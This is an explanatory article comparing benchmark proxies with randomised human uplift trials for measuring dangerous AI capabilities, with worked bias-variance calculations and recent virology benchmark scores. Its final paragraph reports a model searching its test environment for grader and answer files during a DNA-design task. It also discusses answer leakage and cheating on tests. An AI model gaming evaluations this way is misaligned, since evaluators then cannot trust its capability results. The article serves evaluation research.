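# Proxy benchmarks or direct uplift trials: how to measure dangerous AI capabilities

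## What evaluators want to know, and the two ways they measure it

Dangerous-capability evaluations test AI systems for abilities that could help people cause serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer networks. Developers do much of this testing before they release a new model, to find out whether it would let someone do serious harm that they could not do otherwise. A chatbot that recites a virology textbook adds little if the textbook is in the library. Evaluators measure this in two main ways. They score the system by itself on a set of test tasks, or they recruit people, give the system to some of them, and see whether those people get further than the rest.

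The answer can affect when a model is released. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide which models need extra protection. The framework counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or when economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. In it, OpenAI promises not to release a model above certain levels of capability until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI also has legal duties to assess such risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it plans to meet them under California's frontier AI law and other laws. The evidence can arrive after the decision. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" that its model Astra had reached Critical, the higher of the policy's two levels, for cyberattacks. After further tests, it announced on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, that the model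 did meet that level. OpenAI is now rewriting the policy, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the wording quoted below is from version 2, dated April 2025.

### The basic terms

A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, how they might do it, and what currently stops them. For example, a science graduate acting alone might want to recreate a known pathogen but have never worked in a laboratory. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, is reached when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

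A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as three hundred exam questions on why laboratory experiments fail. Evaluators score an AI system on these tasks without a human user. The score is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for what evaluators want to know.

Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get a system's best performance through prompting, tools or extra training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, at first exploited 5% of a common class of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several. For this reason, OpenAI tests a version of each model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best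 tools OpenAI has. The company still treats the result as a lower bound on what users might later get out of the model.

Uplift is the difference between what people can achieve with an AI system and what they can achieve without it. A chatbot provides uplift if, for example, it helps a group of novices finish a laboratory task they would otherwise have abandoned. An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have AI access with people who don't, usually after assigning them to the two groups at random. A trial with forty volunteers might randomly choose twenty to get a chatbot and the internet, while the other twenty, the control group, get only the internet.

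The control group keeps its ordinary tools, including web search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that removing web search would lower the group's results and so exaggerate what the AI adds. They also recommend a condition in which the AI does the task alone, because without it a trial cannot distinguish people who worked with the model from people who copied its answer.

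*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for AI trials, lists competing definitions of "uplift." RAND, the research institute, uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI safety institute uses it for gains by bad actors, and OpenAI has at times used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The paper also objects that the word presupposes a gain. AI access can also have no effect on people's performance, or mislead them and make it worse, and a trial has to be able to detect either result.

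### Stating uplift as a number

Suppose that 10% of the control group and 15% of the group with AI complete a task. The uplift is 15 − 10 = 5 percentage points, which means 50 more successes for every thousand people who try. The risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, is 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5. The number of extra successes can't be worked out from the ratio alone, because a rise from 0.2% to 0.3%, or one more success per thousand, also gives 1.5.

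Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units and so, they argue, allows comparison across tasks. That works better for success rates than for marks out of a hundred, where the ratio depends on what the examiners decided a zero should mean. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating that result as a flag for a new capability and giving it the closest scrutiny, which makes sense for a task that no unaided novice could do. In a small trial, though, everyone in the control group may fail by chance, and the ratio is then infinite whether one person in the AI group succeeded or all of them did. The difference in percentage points distinguishes those cases.

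### Specifying the target

The target is the real-world quantity evaluators want to learn. It has no definite value until they specify the system, the user, the task, the comparison and the date. OpenAI specifies several of these in its High threshold for biology. The user is a "novice", which OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The task is to create a known biological or chemical threat, and the comparison is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

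Other developers have set their thresholds differently. An earlier version of the policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also concerned people with basic technical training, but it included nuclear and radiological weapons and covered deploying a weapon as well as making or obtaining one. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post updated in April 2026, added a lower set of thresholds to its framework. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the old and new levels for weapons concern the same low- to medium-resourced actors and differ in whether the harm would be "severe" or "significant". The same model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's, even if both companies evaluated it correctly.

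Two evaluators can correctly report opposite findings about the same model if they compare it with different baselines. Suppose last year's model helped novices a lot, and a new model helps them about as much. An evaluator who compares the new model with the tools of 2021 will report a large uplift, because this comparison measures what AI has added since then. An evaluator who compares it with everything people can already use, including last year's model, will report almost none, because this comparison measures only what the new release adds.

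Trials run today tend to fall between the two, because a 2021 baseline without AI help is hard to recreate in 2026. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that a control group with "basic internet access" may get help from AI without looking for it, since search engines now have AI built in and a growing share of online text comes from AI. Participants can also go home and ask a commercial chatbot.

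The thresholds that evaluators test against also change, so a test that worked well for an earlier threshold may be poorly suited to the revised one. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

This is one reason to be careful with lists of past results. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate nine public evaluations. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a weapon, answered questions or attempted a cybersecurity challenge, and the examiners used different criteria. The available ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5. The spread partly reflects chance and differences between models, but the evaluations also measured different things, so an average would not describe any of them.

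Two analysts can even get different answers from a single trial, because some people in the AI group will hardly use the AI. One analyst might estimate the effect of being offered access, averaged over everyone in the group. The other might estimate the effect only on those who used the system, which is usually larger when the AI helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore asks researchers to choose which effect to estimate before they collect data. It also provides a template for stating a result. The template has blanks for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the comparison and the study period, and a claim that does not fit it probably goes beyond what the trial supports.

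### Three kinds of validity

Methodologists have standard terms for the ways a measurement can go wrong. Construct validity is how well a score captures the ability it is meant to measure. Internal validity is the degree to which a difference between two groups comes from AI access alone. External validity is how well a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and AI systems.

Benchmarks have most trouble with the first and last of these. A high mark on questions about laboratory work may reflect memorised textbook material, and it doesn't show whether a beginner could act on the model's advice. A benchmark doesn't compare groups of people, so internal validity hardly comes up, but the benchmark also cannot show that AI access caused anyone to do better. A randomised trial can show this if the control group doesn't use AI and the developer doesn't update the model during the trial.

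Strength on one count does not make up for weakness on another. A well-run trial with a badly chosen outcome gives what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question". Trials of dangerous capabilities run this risk because researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. They use harmless stand-in tasks instead, which are also proxies. Unlike a benchmark, however, a trial includes the human user and sometimes hands-on laboratory work.

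### SecureBio's ordering of evidence

In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds benchmarks of this kind, ranks the available evidence by how convincing it is. The bottom tier is theoretical argument, which includes reasoning from the failures of past bioweapons programmes, interviews with experts, and forecasting exercises. Such arguments require few resources and drew the first researchers and funders into the field, but they rarely persuade sceptics because they don't systematically measure what a model can do.

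The second tier consists of evaluations run on the model alone. These range from multiple-choice biology exams to long tasks in a simulated research environment, and include experts questioning a model by hand. Evaluators can repeat these tests cheaply on every new model. But the tests are less realistic, and SecureBio, which defends benchmarks, concedes that the link between scores and potential harm is "poorly understood".

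The third kind of test is the real-world uplift study, in which people attempt biological work in a laboratory, with or without AI. SecureBio considers these studies the most convincing evidence available before an attack, but they need many participants and long preparation. It estimates that they cost millions of dollars, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for developing a benchmark. It hopes that a few good trials could show which benchmark scores predict uplift, so that evaluators could rely more on the cheaper tests.

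The top tier is actual incidents and near-misses. These are fully realistic, but incidents provide evidence only after harm has been done. Even this evidence might not be decisive, because investigators would have to establish that the AI made the difference, and SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have managed without it.

The ranking holds only for studies done well. A weekend experiment with ten friends in a rented laboratory would belong to the third tier by design, but SecureBio rates such experiments barely above anecdote. A careful benchmark is worth more. The gap between the second and third tiers is also wide, and a reader who commented on the post suggested filling it with exercises in which people write a laboratory plan, with or without a model, and an expert judges the plan. Trials at a computer do roughly this, since they include human users but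 no laboratory work.

OpenAI's procedure has a similar division. Every model that the policy covers goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests that OpenAI describes as proxies. OpenAI sets a warning score for each test in advance. An internal advisory group can ask for further evidence from "deep dives", which may include laboratory studies. If no test reaches its warning score, the group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and stop there, so OpenAI can decide on a release without running a trial.

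### Precise but off-centre, noisy but closer

Evaluators want to know how many novices would complete a laboratory task with a model's help. A benchmark measures something else, the share of questions the model answers correctly, and measures it precisely. A model that scores 80% on a thousand questions will score about the same tomorrow, and adding similar questions will make the score vary even less. But the share of novices who succeed might be far lower, because people fumble steps that the model described correctly. Or a model with a poor score might help more than expected, because users find better ways to prompt it than the evaluators did. More questions of the same kind will not close either gap, because the gap is bias, the part of the error that remains however often the measurement is repeated.

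In the invented trial described earlier, the true success rates are 10% without AI and 15% with it, and each group has twenty people. On average, two people succeed without AI and three with it. If one more person in the control group happens to succeed, the trial shows no uplift. A repeat with forty different volunteers could show a success rate three times as high with AI. This scatter is variance, and it shrinks as the groups grow. The trial is closer than a proxy benchmark to what evaluators want to know, because it measures people doing a task, but the result of any single small trial can be far from the true uplift. It can also be biased, if control participants use AI at home or if volunteers try less hard than a determined attacker would. Total error is the square of the bias plus the variance.

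Some researchers have responded to the noise by giving up on a numerical estimate of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an attempt to take volunteers through a test protocol, after which the team concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They would rather record in detail how AI changes the way people work, and they argue that regulators do not currently face a go/no-go decision that needs a single answer. That argument is hard to reconcile with capability thresholds, because a developer that must strengthen its safeguards above a threshold has to decide whether its model has crossed it. The argument is stronger where the decision rests on judgement, as it does at OpenAI, whose advisory group weighs all the available evidence along with the scores. A record of where novices got stuck, and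 whether the model helped them continue, is useful to such a group even when the trial is too small to give a reliable success rate.

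## How bias and variance decide between the two measures

Mean squared error is the average squared distance between an estimate and the target, and it equals squared bias plus variance. Evaluators can use it to calculate how much bias a precise measure can have before a noisy one becomes the better choice.

### Splitting the error in two

Call the target T, and call the result of one run of the measurement X. Over many repetitions the results have an average, m. The error of any single run then has two parts:

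X − T = (X − m) + (m − T)

The first bracket is the distance between this run and the average run. The second is the bias, which is the same every time. Squaring both sides gives:

(X − T)² = (X − m)² + 2(X − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²

Now average over all the runs. The first term on the right becomes the variance, and the last is the squared bias. The middle term vanishes, because m − T is a fixed number and X − m averages to zero, with runs above the average balancing runs below it. This leaves:

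mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the true uplift is 10 points, and a measurement gives 12 half the time and 16 the other half. The errors are 2 and 6, so the mean squared error is (4 + 36) ÷ 2 = 20. The average result is 14, so the bias is 4 and its square is 16. Each result is 2 points from that average, so the variance is 4. The squared bias and the variance add up to the mean squared error, since 16 + 4 = 20.

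An unbiased measure can still be far from the truth in every run. Deaton and Cartwright (2018) point out in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that an estimate that is much too high half the time and equally too low the other half is unbiased, and they write that accepting some bias in exchange for precision "will often make sense". In medical trials whose design changes as results come in, biased estimates often have a smaller mean squared error than unbiased ones, according to the review *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*. The estimate with the least variance doesn't always have the least error either. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares three ways to estimate how well a machine-learning model will perform after a given amount of tuning. One had no bias and another had the least variance,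 but the third, which had some bias and some variance, came closest on average.

### Why more questions don't remove bias

If a model answers 80% of a certain kind of question correctly, its score on a test of 400 such questions has a standard error of 2 points. (The standard error is the square root of the variance, and measures the typical size of the chance variation.) With 1,600 questions, the standard error falls to 1 point. Both scores vary around an average of 80%, so the extra questions shrink X − m in the formula but don't change m − T.

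Surveys have the same problem when the people who respond differ from those who don't. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of how many Indian adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine in mid-2021. One typically had about 25,000 respondents and the other about 2,700. The larger survey's error averaged 37% and the smaller one's 14%, measured against figures from India's vaccination portal. The larger survey also had the narrower margin of error, so a reader who judged them by stated precision would have trusted the less accurate one.

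### The break-even bias

Suppose a model raises novices' success rate on a laboratory task from 10% to 20%, an uplift of 10 percentage points, and researchers run a trial with 75 people in each group. Each person either succeeds or fails, so the variance of one person's result is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 without AI and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 with it. Averaging over 75 people divides each variance by 75, and the variance of the difference between two independent groups is the sum of their variances. The variance of the estimated uplift is therefore (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 75 = 0.0033, or about 33 squared percentage points, and its standard error is 5.8 points. In about 19 in 20 such trials, the estimated uplift would be between −1 and 21 points.

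We assume for now that the trial has no bias, so its mean squared error is 33.3. Evaluators also have a prediction of the uplift based on a benchmark score, with a standard error of 1 point and an unknown bias, b. The prediction's mean squared error is b² + 1, which is lower than the trial's if b² is below 32.3, or if the bias is smaller than about 5.7 points in either direction. Even a prediction that averaged 15 points, 50% above the true uplift of 10, would have a lower mean squared error than the trial.

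With 300 people per arm, the trial's variance falls to 8.3 and the break-even bias to about 2.7 points. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of break-even a "bias threshold" and calculates it for methods that combine the two estimates instead of choosing one.

Evaluators can also express a bias as a number of volunteers. *Missing data as data* describes the effective sample size of a large but unrepresentative dataset, which is the size of the random sample that would have the same mean squared error. Similarly, an unbiased trial would need 2,500 ÷ (b² + 1) people per arm to match the prediction's mean squared error.

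| Bias of the prediction | Mean squared error | People per arm in an equally accurate trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1 | 2,500 |
| 2 points | 5 | 500 |
| 5 points | 26 | 96 |
| 10 points | 101 | 25 |

With a bias of only 2 points, the prediction is as accurate as a trial with 500 people per arm, instead of 2,500. In the bottom row, making the benchmark long enough to remove all chance variation from its score would reduce the mean squared error from 101 to 100, and the prediction would still be as accurate as a trial with 25 people per arm.

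### Turning a score into uplift

Evaluators need a rule for converting benchmark scores into percentage points of uplift, because a model that correctly answers 80% of questions about failed experiments might raise novices' success rate by 2 points or by 30. The standard error of 1 point in the example is calculated assuming the conversion rule is correct, so it covers only chance variation in the score.

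In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) built such a rule for cyberattacks from experts' estimates. They used five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges. The easiest had taken the fastest human team 7 minutes, and the hardest five and a half hours. For each task, the experts imagined a model that could solve that task but nothing harder, and estimated the chance that a criminal group using it would succeed in creating malware. The researchers gave them a baseline of 25% without a model, which came from forecasters. The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the benchmark's most advanced tasks.

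In terms of uplift, the second range runs from 15 to 40 points, which is wide enough to allow biases far larger than the break-even in the example. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded answers from two experts who had misread what was being asked. Nobody has checked the rule against the success of real or simulated criminal groups, so its bias is unknown.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends this approach to whole risk models, which often contain tens of quantities. Experts estimate each quantity at five levels of capability, discuss their answers and revise them. The paper presents expert judgement as an intermediate step towards the ideal, a rule that derives risk directly from capability. With only five levels, two models of noticeably different ability can receive the same risk estimate.

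If evaluators had scores and trial results for many models, they could fit the rule to data instead, but noise in the scores would then create another bias. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) analyses this problem for researchers who predict long-term outcomes from short-term measurements. Noise weakens the measured relation between proxy and outcome, so the fitted line is too flat and the predicted effects are too small. If a fifth of the variation in scores were noise, a simple fitted line would shrink a true difference of 10 points between two models to about 8. This bias shrinks as researchers add more proxies, and longer tests would also reduce it by making the scores less noisy. Extra questions otherwise leave bias unchanged, and here they would reduce only the part caused by noise.

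### Why the bias is hard to measure

Evaluators could estimate the bias by testing the same model both ways and subtracting the trial's result from the prediction. But Oberst and colleagues show that when the two estimates are independent, the bias is at least as hard to measure as the uplift itself, because the variance of the difference between the estimates is the sum of their variances.

In the example, the variance of the gap is 1 + 33.3 = 34.3, so its standard error is 5.9 points. Evaluators want to know whether the bias is below 5.7 points. The gap would exceed 5.7 points in about a third of such comparisons even if the prediction had no bias, and it would be below 5.7 points in nearly a quarter of them even if the bias were 10 points.

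No method that mixes in a possibly biased estimate does better than the unbiased estimate at every level of bias. Oberst and colleagues give the example of a number picked in advance without looking at any data. It has no variance, and it beats the trial if it happens to lie near the truth, but the person who picked it can't know that it does. Evaluators therefore need some outside reason to think the bias is small, such as a series of earlier models for which they have both scores and trial results.

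### Ranking models and checking thresholds

When evaluators only need to know which of two models is more dangerous, a bias that is the same for both cancels, and the more precise measure is much better. Suppose the true uplifts are 10 and 14 points, and the benchmark-based prediction is 5 points too high for both. The predictions average 15 and 19, so the difference is still 4 points. With a standard error of 1 point each, the predictions put the models in the right order more than 99% of the time. Two separate trials with 75 people per arm would do so only about 68% of the time.

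However, the bias has to be the same for both models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) cites evidence that developers increasingly tune the training data of newer models to resemble benchmark tasks. It also reports that estimating a full benchmark score from a small subset of questions, a common shortcut, fails for the best-performing models. Suppose the weaker model in the example had been trained on data resembling the benchmark tasks, so that its prediction was 5 points too high while the stronger model's was accurate. The predictions would average 15 for the weaker model and 14 for the stronger one, and evaluators would rank the two wrongly about three times out of four.

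A constant bias does not cancel when evaluators compare one model with a capability threshold. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards once uplift exceeds 8 points, and the model's true uplift is 10. A prediction biased 5 points low would average 5 points, and with a standard error of 1 point it would exceed 8 only about once in 700 repetitions. The trial, with its standard error of 5.8 points, would exceed 8 about 63% of the time, yet the prediction has the lower mean squared error, 26 against 33. Mean squared error ignores the direction of a bias, so it would be the same if the prediction were 5 points too high, but the prediction would then exceed the threshold practically every time and the developer would strengthen its safeguards.

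The usual ways of choosing a proxy can miss a constant bias. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) rates a proxy by how closely its estimated effect correlates with the true long-term effect. Adding 20 points to all of the proxy's effects would not change that correlation. A proxy with an excellent rating could therefore rank models well and still put all of them on the wrong side of a threshold.

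### The trial's own bias

The calculations so far have treated the trial as unbiased, which is true only for the effect on its own volunteers and task. Evaluators care about other people attempting something more dangerous. *Target Validity and the Hierarchy of Study Designs* (Westreich, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines "target bias" as the difference between a study's estimate and the true effect in the population of interest. Target bias is the sum of the bias from poor internal validity and the bias from poor external validity, and randomisation addresses only the first. Westreich and colleagues reviewed the randomised trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016. Only 21% discussed whether their results would generalise, and none adjusted them to a target population.

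Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, because if two populations have different success rates without AI, AI can't both add the same number of percentage points to each rate and multiply each by the same factor. The invented trial found a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose the people in the threat model would succeed 30% of the time without AI. If AI added 10 percentage points, as in the trial, their rate would rise to 40%. If it doubled their rate, as it also did in the trial, the result would be 60%. We can't tell from the trial which figure is right, and both may be wrong.

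In the same example, suppose the model would raise success by only 6 points among the people in the threat model, attempting the real task. The trial still averages 10, so its bias is 4 points and its mean squared error is 4² + 33.3 = 49.3. The prediction is now closer on average if its bias, measured against the real-world figure of 6, is below about 7.0 points, up from 5.7. With 300 people per arm, the break-even is 4.8 points, up from 2.7. Even a trial with unlimited volunteers would miss by 4 points, so a prediction with a bias below 3.9 would be closer on average.

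The trial's bias also weakens the check described above, because the gap between the prediction and the trial result estimates the difference between their biases. If both overstate real-world uplift by 4 points, they will agree on average, and evaluators may take the agreement as confirmation that the prediction is accurate.

Economists have used real data to compare two imperfect measures of this kind. Pritchett and Sandefur (2015), in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, considered a policymaker who wants to know the effect of a programme such as microcredit in one country and can use either non-randomised data from that country, which may be biased, or a randomised experiment from somewhere else. Estimates from the local non-randomised data had a lower mean squared error. This advantage shrank as the number of experiments elsewhere grew, but it did not necessarily reverse.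 In a World Bank blog post reviewing a related working paper by the same two economists, Özler explained that the argument requires effects to differ more between places than good and bad estimates differ within one place.

Whether the same holds for uplift depends on how those gaps compare for AI. A trial of last year's model on student volunteers resembles an experiment from another country. But the economists' local data measured the outcome of interest in the right units, whereas a benchmark score has to be converted into an estimate of uplift. The conversion rule adds error that the economists did not face.

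### When the same bias enters many decisions

Developers release models repeatedly and may use the same benchmark each time. Chance errors in separate trials tend to cancel out over many decisions, while a shared bias pushes every decision the same way. In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, Ting and Hung (2025) ask whether a biased measure is ever acceptable when the same measure informs many decisions. They model a company that tests product changes and launches those that look good enough.

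The product has one adjustable setting, x. Its best value is 0, and any other value costs the company ½rx², where r is a constant. In each round, the company considers moving the setting one step up or one step down, with equal probability, and runs an experiment to measure the effect. It makes the change if the result passes a statistical test. Good changes pass more often than bad ones, so the setting moves towards 0, but it never settles there because some bad changes pass by luck. When noise is large compared with the effects, the setting eventually wanders around its best value with a variance of α/2θ. Here α is the chance that a change with no effect passes the test, and θ is the strength of the pull towards the best value, which is greater when the experiments are more precise.

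Now the company switches to a proxy whose signal-to-noise ratio is γ times higher, but which is highest at some other setting, μ. The average long-run cost becomes ½r(μ² + α/2γθ), which again contains a squared bias plus a variance. The proxy leaves the company better off if

μ² < (α/2θ)(1 − 1/γ)

The right-hand side is the variance that the switch removes. If noise alone gives the setting a variance of 100, the setting is typically 10 steps from the best value. A proxy with twice the signal-to-noise ratio halves that variance, so it is worth using if μ is less than about 7 steps from the best value. Even a proxy with no noise would be worth using only if μ were within 10 steps.

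So some bias remains acceptable even over an unlimited number of decisions, because it stops accumulating once the setting reaches μ and the company sees no gain in moving further. Ting and Hung also find that a bias which only shrinks every measured effect towards zero does no lasting harm, provided it improves the signal-to-noise ratio. But doubling μ quadruples the loss from bias, while doubling the noise relative to the signal only doubles the loss from noise. They therefore suggest that companies put more weight on reducing bias as a product gets closer to its best state.

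Several of the model's assumptions fail for decisions about dangerous capabilities. The company can reverse a bad change in a later round, but a developer can't take back an AI model's weights after publishing them, and nobody can undo an attack. The result describes the average after many small steps, but developers make relatively few releases, and one of them could cause most of the harm. The model also assumes that errors in either direction are equally bad, and that the best setting and the proxy's bias stay fixed. The finding about shrunken effects doesn't carry over to thresholds. A measure that halved every uplift would give 5 points for an AI model whose true uplift was 10, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the AI model was below a threshold of 8.

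The model's steps also go up or down with equal probability, whereas successive AI models mostly become more capable. If five releases in a row each had a true uplift of 10 points, and the threshold were still 8, a developer relying on the prediction that is 5 points too low would miss all five more than 99% of the time. With a separate trial of 75 people per arm for each release, the chance of missing all five would be below 1%, but the trials would require 750 volunteers in total. The trials would also produce false alarms. If all five models had a true uplift of only 6 points, at least one trial result would be above 8 about 90% of the time.

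## Evidence from benchmarks: what the scores show and where they mislead

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined how eight AI companies test their models for biological risk. The public benchmarks that came up most often were the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about virology experiments that have gone wrong; LAB-Bench, which covers the everyday tasks of a biology researcher; and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which tests textbook-style knowledge of hazardous biology and chemistry. Models now beat human experts on the VCT, on WMDP and on much of LAB-Bench. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such tests is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous.

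### How the VCT and LAB-Bench work

SecureBio developed the VCT, and Götting and colleagues published it in 2025. Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image. The writers wanted questions that a web search would not answer, and they left out overtly hazardous material. Four to ten statements follow each question, and the test-taker has to pick out the correct ones. There is no partial credit:

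accuracy = (number of questions where the selected set exactly matches the correct set) ÷ (number of questions)

Blind guessing earns almost nothing under this rule. A question with four statements has 16 possible selections, and one with ten has 1,024.

The rule also magnifies small differences in knowledge. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). If every question had six statements and test-takers judged each one independently, those scores would mean judging about 78% and 87% of the statements correctly. A model that doubles the experts' score may therefore be only moderately better at telling true statements from false ones.

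The experts worked under reasonable conditions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that experts taking tests in this format had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. But the baseline depends on the question set. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports an average human score of 40% on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, nearly double the VCT figure.

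LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024, consists of multiple-choice questions on finding results in papers, reading figures, using databases, handling DNA sequences and correcting laboratory protocols. For the protocol questions, known as ProtocolQA, the writers insert an error into a published procedure, describe the result, and ask how to fix the procedure. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

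Changing the answer format can move models from above the experts to below them. Ho and Berg counted LAB-Bench as largely saturated by mid-2025, meaning that leading models were close to the highest achievable scores. But when OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers, every model it reported scored below the 42% median of 19 PhD scientists. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to LAB-Bench with more than 1,900 tasks. Most require written answers, and many require the model to find the right paper or database entry first. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the original. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to the more realistic tasks, although many of the questions are also new. On the VCT, however, Ho and Berg report that the select-all-that-apply format is harder for models than writing an answer.

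### The latest scores and how precise they are

The best VCT scores more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025, and have risen more slowly since. In April 2026, SecureBio measured a score of 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than that of any expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship.

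Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also exceed the expert baseline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model, Beam, with twelve other open-weight models on the text-only questions from a revised VCT and three other SecureBio tests. Two of the three have the VCT's format and cover work with dangerous human pathogens and routine molecular biology. The third, World-Class Biology, requires written answers on matters that only a handful of specialists know.

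| Test | Questions | Expert reference score | Best of 13 models | Standard error of best score | Beam's score and rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 4.8 points | 52%, joint 3rd |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% (Beam) | 4.9 points | 61%, 1st |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 3.5 points | 48.5%, 8th |
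| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 5.1 points | 37.9%, 8th |

The standard errors in the table are √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. They assume that a model answers a question the same way every time. Reflection AI averaged three runs, so the true errors are somewhat smaller if answers vary between runs.

These tests still separate strong models from weak ones, but they hardly separate the leaders. Scores on the molecular biology test range from 43.2% to 59.3%, a gap too large to be chance. On the human pathogen test, the five best models are within one point of each other, which is about a fifth of a standard error. Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Even so, if their results on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5, the gap between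 them on the text-only VCT would have a standard error of about 4.8 points. GLM-5.2's lead over Beam is smaller than that, at 4.4 points. GLM-5.2's score can't be compared directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's, because the text-only set leaves out the questions with images.

It isn't clear why the best VCT scores have clustered in the fifties. If experts disagree about the correct answers to many questions, models may be approaching the highest score the answer key allows. Ho and Berg note that some VCT questions reach the limits of expert consensus, but they consider an error rate of 50% implausible for such a carefully reviewed test.

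SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, a much smaller margin than the errors in the table. With 322 questions, the formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points. SecureBio runs each model at least ten times, and its margin probably describes how much the score varies between runs on the same questions. If so, it is the right margin for predicting the next run, but too narrow for a claim about virology troubleshooting in general.

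Details of the set-up can matter more than either margin. Some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, and the scoring software treated their answers as missing until Reflection AI removed the sign. Web search and the ability to run code greatly improved results on several parts of LABBench2, but helped much less with questions that required specialised databases. Results from the same tester can also differ by several points. SecureBio first measured 53.2% ± 0.6% for GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology. It later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for the older model. The released version, the test set-up or both may have changed in between.

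Refusals can outweigh all of this. On the human pathogen test, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90%. If a model refuses 35% of the questions and answers 66% of the rest correctly, its score is 66% when evaluators exclude refusals and 43% when they count them as wrong. Excluding refusals is risky because the questions a model agrees to answer may be easier than the ones it refuses. It can also leave too few answers to score reliably. If a model refused 90% of a hundred-question test, its score would be based on only ten answers.

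### Errors that overstate the danger

Benchmark answers can leak into a model's training data, letting the model score well by recalling them. Developers guard against this by keeping some questions private and by planting marker text that makes leaked copies easy to find. A model with web access can also look up answers during the test. OpenAI blocks certain websites in these tests, and reviewers check any run that an automated classifier flags for cheating.

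A model can also learn patterns in how tests are written, for example that the longest option is often correct. Agents with access to a computer may also look for the answers. In a DNA-design task, Beam searched its test environment for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers. Reflection AI found that these searches revealed nothing useful, but on a less carefully prepared test they could have raised the score.

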